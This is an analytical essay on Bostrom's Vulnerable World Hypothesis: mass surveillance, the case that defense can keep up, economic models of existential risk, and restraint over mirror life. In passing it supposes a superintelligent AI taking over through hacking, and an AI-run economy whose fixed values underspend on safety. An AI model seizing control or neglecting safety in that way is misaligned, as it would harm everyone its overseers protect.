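Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with an imaginary system called the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

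If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", a 24-hour office complex where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, police unit or drone. The police may arrest a person who ignores repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encrypted messages would offer no protection, because the cameras would see everything people typed or read.

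The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the system shows an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

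Bostrom suggests that society might drift toward total surveillance because each step is convenient or profitable, or that a frightening discovery might lead governments to build it in a hurry. Without it, governments might do something worse, such as imprisoning anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Making only people on a list of suspects wear surveillance tags could then be the milder policy. This strengthens the case for surveillance, since in such a crisis people would not realistically keep the freedom they have today even without it.

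### What the system would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. At that rate, monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output in 2019 was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The system would therefore have cost about 1.2 percent of output by the first measure and a little under 0.8 percent by the second, so the claim was correct only at purchasing power parity.

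At $140 per person, the cost for about 8.3 billion people in 2026 would be $1.16 trillion. That is 0.9 percent of the output that the IMF projects for the year at market rates, and 0.5 percent at purchasing power parity. But much of the growth in output since 2019 is inflation. The IMF's growth rates imply that real output at market rates rose by only about 19 percent, so if the $140 is in 2019 prices, the cost is about 1.1 percent of output at market rates.

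Market exchange rates are the better measure for cameras and computer chips, which trade internationally, and purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers. The claim is roughly right by either measure. The $140 figure is much less certain, because Bostrom gives it as a hypothetical and does not estimate what the system would cost.

Much of the cost would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose an officer spends five minutes on each alert. If the software flagged each wearer once every 1,000 days, the world would need about 86,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If it flagged everyone once a day, the number would rise to about 86 million, and even at $50 a shift the officers alone would cost more than the whole $1.16 trillion. Bostrom thinks the system could plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons,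 but he gives no figures for these savings.

### Why build it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that waiting until a particular danger appears may not leave enough time to respond. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a result in *Science*, and a week later a popular blogger explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to act, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and winning political support would take even longer.

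International agreements are slow as well. During the Cold War, both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war and could have reduced it substantially by giving up most of their weapons. This would also have saved money, since the United States alone spent $5.8 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on the nuclear arms race. After decades of effort, they achieved only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might produce a stronger response, but it might also give states stronger reasons to cheat. Bostrom acknowledges a more encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

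He adds that the time available could be negative, meaning the world would need protection before the danger was clear to everyone. This could happen if people were able to deny the danger, or if explaining it would teach attackers what to do.

The timing argument is strongest for dangers that spread suddenly. It is weaker for technologies that only a few laboratories can use at first, because governments might then have time to build broader controls. Nobody knows how many black balls would spread suddenly, so it is unclear how urgent it is to start early.

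Bostrom suggests building the system early but keeping it on standby, using little of its power until an emergency. Civilization would then already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because that condition concerns what states can do. He concedes that a standby system could make oppression more likely. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that home cameras might be used lawfully for years, with a warrant each time, until someone with worse intentions took control of them.

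His main safeguard is structured transparency, which means designing how information flows through the system. Several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information they legitimately need, with the rest removed or made anonymous.

Requiring more parties to agree blocks more abuse but also more legitimate requests. Suppose there are five parties, each with a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request and a 95 percent chance of approving a legitimate one in time. If all five must agree, only one in 100,000 abusive requests succeeds, but almost a quarter of legitimate requests fail. If any three are enough, about 0.9 percent of abusive requests succeed, as do 99.9 percent of legitimate ones. These figures assume that the parties decide independently, but a government that can pressure one of them can probably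 pressure the others.

Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and even a perfect system might inspire copies elsewhere that lack its safeguards. But he also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a more reckless one during a crisis.

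### How much power the argument requires

Bostrom describes his argument as a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, one that counts in their favor without settling the matter. The argument supports giving police only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. It does not support enforcing minor laws more strictly or suppressing unpopular opinions, although police could use the same surveillance cameras for both.

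Global governance could be similarly narrow. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development and use of potential black balls, and handle the worst problems of shared resources. States could still disagree about everything else. Bostrom adds that the governing power would not have to be fully legitimate. In theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency could fill the role. He notes that a world with such a superpower would presumably already have a weak form of global governance.

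Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in biotechnology. He would let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. He would also discourage amateur genetic engineering, for example through licenses, because he doubts that benefits such as glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk of spreading dangerous skills. Better systems for whistleblowers could help expose misconduct inside laboratories. Monitoring laboratories and their suppliers is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone, but it would achieve little against a method that required neither.

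### Later arguments for governing human survival

Other scholars have since defended stronger governance to help humanity survive. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that security policy should aim to protect humankind from threats of its own making, and that the usual focus on national security can make those threats worse. In a companion article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argues that weapons able to destroy humanity have made it unsafe to rely on separate states, military force and a balance of power.

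Sears also asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. In his doctoral dissertation, which the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)* summarizes, he studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention, and the politics of AI since 2014. He concluded that success depends mainly on agreement among the great powers, and that efforts fail when those powers fear one another more than the common threat. This conclusion supports Bostrom's doubts about last-minute cooperation but also suggests that great powers could sometimes act together without a world government.

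*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies Sears's idea to nuclear weapons. It cites a wargame in which 3 of 15 simulated conflicts between the United States and China over Taiwan ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. It also compares two proposals for preventing nuclear war. Craig wants a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war, and argues that the great powers must compromise before a nuclear war because afterwards it would be too late. Deudney prefers deep, verified arms reductions without a world state. He thinks governments are far more likely to accept these than a central authority with decisive military power.

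If Deudney is right, the world could deal with some Type-2a vulnerabilities without a world government. Lewis-Jones favors "common security", in which rivals seek safety together, but explains that states keep nuclear weapons partly because the weapons have become part of their identity. These writers support Bostrom's case for global governance but not his case for mass surveillance, because agreements to limit national arsenals would not stop a private group from releasing a pathogen.

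### Does Bostrom endorse mass surveillance?

Some critics treat Bostrom's paper as a recommendation. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe him as "advocating for the urgency of extensive exceptional measures" and present his hypothesis as an example of how uncritical thinking about security can lead to global surveillance.

Bostrom withholds judgment on whether the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its harms, so he should not be read as wanting governments to build it. He also warns readers not to take his brief treatment of the objections as a sign that they are weak. To recommend the system, he would have to show that the hypothesis is likely enough to be true, that the system would work, and that its benefits would justify the danger of oppression.

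Bostrom does not endorse ubiquitous surveillance, but it is easy to see why people think he does. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" appeared in a policy journal and opens with a list of policy implications, including that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom ends by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there may be the only general solution. He spends several pages on why the world might need these powers and much less space on how they could go wrong. A critic can reasonably worry that the paper makes surveillance easier to promote.

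Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer a "considerable" reason to establish them, and he says that people who take it into account should view such policies more favorably. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, so it is about 50 times as strong for someone who gives the hypothesis a 50 percent chance as for someone who gives it 1 percent.

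## The case that defense can keep up

Bostrom's argument for surveillance and global governance is much weaker if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very probably false, or if people can defend themselves without giving anyone such powers. Several writers argue for one or the other. Showing that defenses usually catch up is not enough, because Bostrom counts a world as vulnerable if civilization would almost certainly be devastated at even one level of technological development. The hardest case for these writers is a weapon that still has an advantage over defenses at technological maturity, when no further invention can help.

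### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is the opposing view that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if humanity stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He worded it this way, rather than simply denying Bostrom's hypothesis, because he wanted a position that is interesting in itself, and he sees a continuum of views between the two.

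Both hypotheses could be true, because Nielsen writes about the end of civilization and Bostrom about devastation. If an easily made weapon would reliably kill 20 percent of the world's people but could never kill everyone, the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's. To use the Friendly World Hypothesis against the case for surveillance, a critic would have to extend it to cover devastation, which makes it a much stronger claim.

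Nielsen writes that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life. This belief supports the familiar policy of pursuing science aggressively and restricting only plainly harmful applications. A government may ban leaded gasoline or asbestos, for example, but not the basic research behind them. Nielsen now doubts that this policy can last forever. He thinks it made sense when even moderate destruction was very difficult, and that the past hundred years of science are a reason to reconsider it. He also complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly view as obvious without arguing for it.

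Nielsen's point about fire, that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings, gives some reason to think defense can keep up. He once thought that the laws of physics and the current level of technology determined whether an easy recipe for catastrophe exists, but he later concluded that accidents of history matter too. For instance, whether a virus can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make. People can change their surroundings, so they may be able to make a dangerous recipe much less harmful.

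However, surroundings can hide a danger. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But somebody with a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If he is right, the inhabitants' long record of safety would be almost no evidence that they were safe, because nobody could have started the fire until somebody understood the science.

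If the Friendly World Hypothesis is true, the hard case does not arise, at least for weapons that would end civilization. Nielsen does not prove the hypothesis, however, and he does not argue that the surroundings will favor defense at technological maturity.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin accepts that some technologies may be extremely dangerous. In response, he wants people to develop technologies that make defense easier than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He set out this philosophy, which he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in a 2023 essay and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization.

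Buterin thinks these aims support each other because free societies do best where defense is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it during the Second World War. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest take control, or to accept a protector who then stays in power.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin responds to Bostrom's "freedom tag" by arguing that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. In a passage that Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Buterin says defenses should "armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that universal surveillance requires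 one dominant power. In a world without one, a state that tried to hunt down every threat would look threatening to its rivals.

Buterin gave 80,000 Hours an example of such armor, using an imaginary plague that kills 45 percent of the people it infects and initially spreads from each of them to 18 others. Wastewater tests detect the virus early, and filters or ultraviolet light clean the air in every room, which he thinks might cut those 18 new infections to nine or fewer. Small local facilities then make a nasal spray vaccine.

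An epidemic shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one new case, so nine is still too many. If masks and staying at home kept 60 percent of people from catching or spreading the virus, each case would cause 3.6 new ones. A vaccine would then have to prevent more than 72 percent of the remaining transmission. No single measure is enough, but together they could stop even this plague if people had installed the filters beforehand and the vaccine came quickly.

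This is a good answer when protection is possible but slow to arrive, but it does not show that protection is always possible. Buterin himself says attackers might make sudden leaps, for example from modifying known viruses to designing unfamiliar ones, or from biology to nanotechnology.

Buterin's argument about technological maturity is stronger for software. If everyone had a perfect tool for finding bugs, developers would run it before release, and attackers using the same tool afterward would find nothing. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that nobody can rewrite the human body the way a programmer rewrites code. Buterin thinks it "very plausible" that the final state of technology will be reasonably good for defense overall, but he mostly assumes this outside software and gives no comparable argument for biology.

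The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that fifty years of defensive work won't help if dangerous AI arrives within five. If legal liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies all approved its use every week. This would be a narrow form of global governance, so even Buterin does not rely on decentralized defense alone.

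### Whether one defense can compensate for another

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, thinks AI probably favors attack. As Wiblin relayed his argument, AI will speed up research in every direction, and a single field where attackers have the advantage could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin replied that fields favoring defense can compensate for fields favoring attack. Cannons defeated castles, he said, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

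One objection is that flawless software and good vaccines each protect against only one kind of threat, and neither stops a missile. Buterin's historical example is also doubtful, because no country has a reliable defense against nuclear weapons.

Strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another when an attacker has to succeed in both, but not when the attacker can choose the easier one. Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a well-protected computer system and a 90 percent chance of spreading a pathogen once it has one. If the group can get the pathogen only by hacking a laboratory, its chance of success is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, so the strong computer security makes up for the weak biological defense. But if the group already has the pathogen, its chance is 90 percent no matter how good the computer security is.

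Buterin's best example is cybersecurity. He says that fixing it would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligent AI has to hack something to take over. It would not prevent a takeover that requires no hacking.

Some defenses help in many fields because they limit the damage no matter which weapon is used. Buterin recommends satellite internet, local solar power and independent food production, since most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains. The same preparations would be useful after a pandemic or a cyberattack. This supports part of his claim, but food and electricity cannot save people from a pathogen that kills them directly. If one field permanently favors attackers, and a successful attack there is enough to devastate civilization, strong defenses in other fields do not compensate.

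### An urn with antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that broad and rapid progress makes disaster less likely. He keeps Bostrom's urn but lets some balls change the color of others. For example, a cheap and effective enough vaccine would stop an engineered virus from being a black ball. In his basic model, nobody can tell a ball's color in advance, and every black ball has its own antidote somewhere in the urn.

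In the simplest case, the urn contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50 percent chance of drawing the black ball first, which destroys them. If they draw both together, they are safe. Tabarrok concludes that having more people inventing at once raises the chance that an antidote will arrive no later than the danger.

His assumptions also let us calculate how much this breadth helps. Suppose an urn of N balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people empty it in equal handfuls of k. The chance that the black ball comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote is (N − k) / (2(N − 1)). For an urn of 100 balls, this is 50 percent with one ball at a time, 45 percent with ten and 25 percent with fifty. A larger handful therefore makes a big difference only if it contains a large share of all the balls. Tabarrok estimates that people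 have already drawn more than 500 million, so in practice drawing a few more at once would help very little.

Speed matters more if civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball, because faster progress shortens the wait for a defense. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a month, halving a 60-month gap between the danger and the defense lowers the cumulative risk from 45 to 26 percent. This doesn't require knowing which inventions are dangerous. Speeding up all technology equally shortens the gap, because the defense is further off than the danger and so is brought forward by more months.

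This works only if people can also deploy the antidote faster. Suppose scientists would discover a vaccine five years before the weapon it protects against, and manufacturing and distributing it would take four years. Everyone would be protected with a year to spare. If research went twice as fast but manufacturing and distribution did not speed up, the vaccine would come only two and a half years before the weapon, and people would be exposed for 18 months. Tabarrok responds by counting something as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even when both appear at the same time. His conclusion then follows, but such antidotes must be much rarer than ordinary protective inventions.

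This argument works only if every black ball has an antidote. Tabarrok defends that assumption by noting that black balls must be extremely rare, perhaps no more than one in 500 million, which leaves an enormous number of white balls to choose from. But the number of white balls doesn't matter if none of them can counter a particular black ball.

He doubts that there is a technology no civilization could survive, but he admits that he cannot disprove it. His model therefore rests on the assumption that no such technology exists. If one does, faster technological development would only lead to its discovery sooner.

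Even if dangerous inventions are rare, that is not very reassuring. If people have made a billion inventions, their survival so far was more likely than not only if each group of 100,000 had at least about a 99.993 percent chance of being safe. Tabarrok calculates that if people made three billion inventions a year at the same odds, they would have only about a 12 percent chance of surviving a single year.

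He also opposes government attempts to pick out dangerous technologies, because a badly chosen ban also delays countermeasures. He argues that a ban on laser isotope separation would stop law-abiding nuclear power companies from using it but have much less effect on states that want bombs. He does not object to researchers and donors choosing the work they think safest.

### Who pays for protection

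Even if an antidote is possible, somebody has to pay for it. Much protection is roughly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay. Nielsen complains that Buterin, like Bostrom, leaves this problem unsolved.

Suppose cleaning the air in an office building costs $1,000 a year, is worth $600 to the owner, and saves other people in the city $2,000 in illness costs. The owner will not do it, although the city as a whole would gain $1,600. A subsidy of a little over $400 would make it worthwhile for the owner, but somebody would have to fund it.

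Covid showed how weak the incentive to build defenses can be, even after a disaster. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that work on better vaccines and cleaner indoor air stalled once the public lost interest, though he thought many useful measures would need at most $5 billion of government money. The weak response to Covid also makes a commenter in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* doubt that anyone will build fast defenses before they are needed. Even after the pandemic, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

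Some of the money that did arrive came by accident. In 2021 Buterin gave a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency to an Indian relief group, expecting it to raise $25 million at most. It raised about $470 million, part of which went to a worldwide project on airborne disease. Donations this lucky are too unusual to plan a civilization's defenses around.

Nielsen suggests taxing companies for the harm their technologies do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". Such a tax works best for harm that is already happening, such as pollution, because officials can measure it. They can only guess at the harm from a catastrophe that has never occurred. He also hopes for new financial instruments, such as quadratic funding, for which Buterin has designed an improvement. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a shared pool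 pays the part that donors didn't give. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, the pool adds nothing. The pool's money therefore goes to projects that many people value.

Two colluding donors could drain the matching pool by contributing huge sums, so Buterin's version limits the matching money for each pair of donors. An attacker who controls k accounts can then extract only an amount proportional to k². This is a clever way to divide the pool, though the money for it still has to be raised separately.

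In *d/acc*, Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a selfish reason to secure it. He concedes that liability does not solve the problem of militaries. It is also weak against the largest disasters, because no company could pay for a billion deaths, and a company would lose everything it owns whether it killed a thousand people or a billion.

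### Whether growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to expect spending on protection to grow. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The risk of catastrophe may therefore rise at first and then fall. The paper is about human extinction and equally complete losses, which are much worse than devastation as Bostrom defines it.

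Let δₜ be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at date t. The probability that civilization survives forever is

S∞ = exp(−∫₀^∞ δₜ dt).

The probability of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the total risk over all future time is finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain, so the hazard rate has to fall toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Stopping technological progress in a world that already has nuclear weapons would therefore not make it safe. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, passing through a dangerous range of levels twice as fast halves the total risk from that range.

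Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology at level A would allow a consumption of A, but the planner permits only a fraction x of it, so that C = Ax. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

that is, a constant δ̄ multiplied by A^α and by x^β. The exponent α measures how strongly better technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. Since x = C/A, the same equation can be written as

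δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β.

If consumption stays the same while technology improves, the hazard falls only if β > α. That is, spending the extra output on safety must lower the hazard by more than the new technology raises it. Doubling A at constant consumption halves the hazard if α = 1 and β = 2, but raises it by 41 percent if α = 2 and β = 1.5.

If β ≤ α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilization. Bostrom's hard case is an example, because no affordable amount of protection is enough. Their assumption that β > α excludes it.

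Survival also requires γ > 1, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption too much for the hazard to fall fast enough. In the paper's main example, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and civilization has a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year jump in progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

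At the long-run rates in this example, people would be giving up about 70 percent of their potential consumption a century after they began making sacrifices, and the hazard would take more than 170 years to halve. Consumption would still grow by 0.8 percent a year, but only because technology grew faster.

Bostrom's urn fits a different version of the model, in which the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each draw carries a fixed risk and policy doesn't respond, drawing faster brings any catastrophe sooner without making it more likely, and stopping altogether is safest. Faster progress can raise the total risk if experiments are more dangerous when run simultaneously than one after another, or lower it if they are less dangerous. Safety policy can make faster progress the safer choice when one measure, such as testing wastewater, covers many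 experiments at once. In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though growth can still be too fast.

According to *Summary*, a digest of David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher objected that consumption caused the risk in an early version of the model, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 paper addresses this by making the hazard depend directly on technology.

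A harder objection to answer is that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Carl Shulman argued this in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a similar doubt about an economy run by AI. If developers fixed the AI's values before anyone realized that growth was increasing the risk, the AI might not spend enough on safety.

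Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Their planner can also ban risky production methods, and they stress that growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. A planner who could enforce such bans on every country and small group would already have much of the policing and global governance that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

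## The case for leaving some technologies undeveloped

If people cannot defend themselves against a technology, they may still be able to avoid building it. A ban that every country and small group must obey seems to need a global authority that the world lacks. But a ban is much easier to maintain if only a few laboratories could break it and hardly anybody wants to. Restraint can therefore replace surveillance more fully for some technologies than for others.

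### Stopping all invention or only some of it

Bostrom calls the decision not to develop technology "relinquishment". He rejects general relinquishment, a halt to all invention, as unrealistic and argues that the resulting "permanent stagnation" would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Limited relinquishment means giving up only particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation. Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would make up for easier bomb-making, and he thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder and more expensive. The comparison is less one-sided for DNA synthesis machines, which could help terrorists but also help biologists develop medicines, and he advises only caution with them.

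To leave a dangerous technology undeveloped on purpose, people have to recognize the danger in advance. Everyone able to build it must then hold back for as long as the danger lasts.

### Mapping technologies in advance

Ćirković proposes his map of possible technologies as a way to recognize dangers early. He accuses Bostrom of treating invention as essentially random, which leaves society to deal with each dangerous technology after it appears. He points out that all three features of the semi-anarchic default condition matter only at that stage.

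The accusation is partly unfair. Ćirković writes that Bostrom mentions technology policy only once, but the first policy implication at the head of Bostrom's paper also concerns it. Ćirković also attacks Bostrom's remark that relinquishment looks "exceedingly unpromising", but that remark concerns only a halt to all invention. Bostrom's urn metaphor does let people feel a ball's texture before they draw it, but he says very little about how anybody would learn to interpret the textures. The map is meant to fill that gap.

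Ćirković thinks technology must always be mappable because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain, usually by reference to existing technologies. For future inventions, he recommends exploratory engineering, which works out what is compatible with known physics and within plausible reach of future scientists. His picture of a finished map comes from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which a character can call up any invention together with all the others it requires. But his main example of current work is a mathematical method that aerospace researchers used to rank alternatives under several imprecise and conflicting criteria. The method ranks options that people already know about, which falls far short of discovering unknown dangers.

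A map of black balls would also show attackers where to look. Ćirković does not discuss this problem, which Bostrom raises about risk assessment in general. Keeping the map secret would be difficult, because many specialists would have to work on it and some might object to the secrecy. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

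A map of dangerous technologies would help attackers more if the weapons on it were easy to make once known to be possible. In the "easy nukes" scenario, warning people about the weapon would almost tell them how to build it. If a weapon would instead take decades of expensive research, a warning would give governments and scientists time to act and give an attacker little of immediate use. Mapmakers could therefore publish the distant dangers and withhold the close ones, although a noticeable gap in the map might also attract attention.

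### Mirror life

Mirror life is the best real example of scientists identifying a possible black ball long before anyone could build it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, so somebody would have to build the bacterium.

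In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. A mirror bacterium would function just like an ordinary one by itself, but its encounters with other organisms would be dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or fail to detect it. The viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. It could then spread like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. Infections on that scale would probably far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

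They considered several defenses, including new antibiotics and resistant crops, and concluded that these would very probably not be enough. The main difficulty is that even if doctors could save some patients with a new drug, nobody could protect every forest, field and ocean while the bacteria spread and evolved. Safeguards built into the bacterium would not solve the problem either, because they could fail through evolution or human error, and other people could make a version without them. Starting early on defense could make a great difference against an ordinary virus, but here it would give only limited or local protection.

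Before the warning, mirror life was a possible Type-0 vulnerability, because researchers might have built it without knowing the risk. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European funders supported related work. Now that the danger is widely known, the greater worry is that someone will build a mirror bacterium despite the warning or because of it.

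The evidence for the danger is incomplete. According to Ireland, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria could evade immune systems. Some of the sugars that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, wants scientists to test this directly, which they can do without building anything that brings mirror life closer.

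Leaving a technology undeveloped can be reasonable even if the danger is unlikely, when little is lost by doing so. Adamala and colleagues write that mirror bacteria might help to manufacture useful drugs, but that other methods can make the same molecules. If there were only a 1 percent chance that a release would kill 15 percent of humanity, the expected toll would still be about 12 million deaths. The benefit would be a somewhat more convenient way of making some medicines.

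### What scientists asked for and what happened next

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that the bacteria were safe. They asked funders to say publicly that they would not support such work. They also wanted rules against making certain key components, such as a complete mirror genome, and asked governments to consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. These controls are meant to ensure that anyone who tries to build a mirror bacterium still faces several difficult, slow and expensive steps.

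They did not want to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting drugs. They also said that most work on building ordinary cells from nonliving parts should continue.

The warning carried unusual weight because some of its 38 authors had hoped to create mirror life. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Further meetings followed, and in 2026 the US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on the science and its governance.

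Funders and international bodies differ in how far they would restrict mirror life. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create it, while the United Kingdom's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for "red lines" and suggested a global forum to define them before mirror life becomes feasible.

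Efforts to prevent mirror life are mostly recommendations and voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Ireland wrote that there was no sign of a moratorium, and Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one even for research aimed directly at creating mirror life. In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues urge the United States to work with China on restraint and to start now on measures that take time, such as treaties and legislation.

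People disagree more about research that could lead to mirror life without aiming at it. One possible component would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a major step toward a living mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody build it, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step. At a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, Gérard Escher argued for narrow, clear red lines instead of global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. A commentary published with the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* instead treats mirror life as a "learning technology".

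Bostrom's image of elastic bands between the balls fits this problem well. Researchers are pulling on two useful balls, mirror drugs and synthetic cells, and may unintentionally drag mirror life closer. The UN board warns that such progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it. RAND researchers have been assessing which advances in neighboring fields might have this effect, which amounts to drawing a small part of Ćirković's map.

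### Why restraint was possible

Bostrom expects little from voluntary restraint among scientists. He compares possible technologies to balls in an urn, and describes the scientific ethos as extracting every ball as quickly as possible and showing it to everyone. The mirror-life researchers published their warning openly, but they stopped working toward creating mirror life, so scientists can sometimes show more restraint than he expects.

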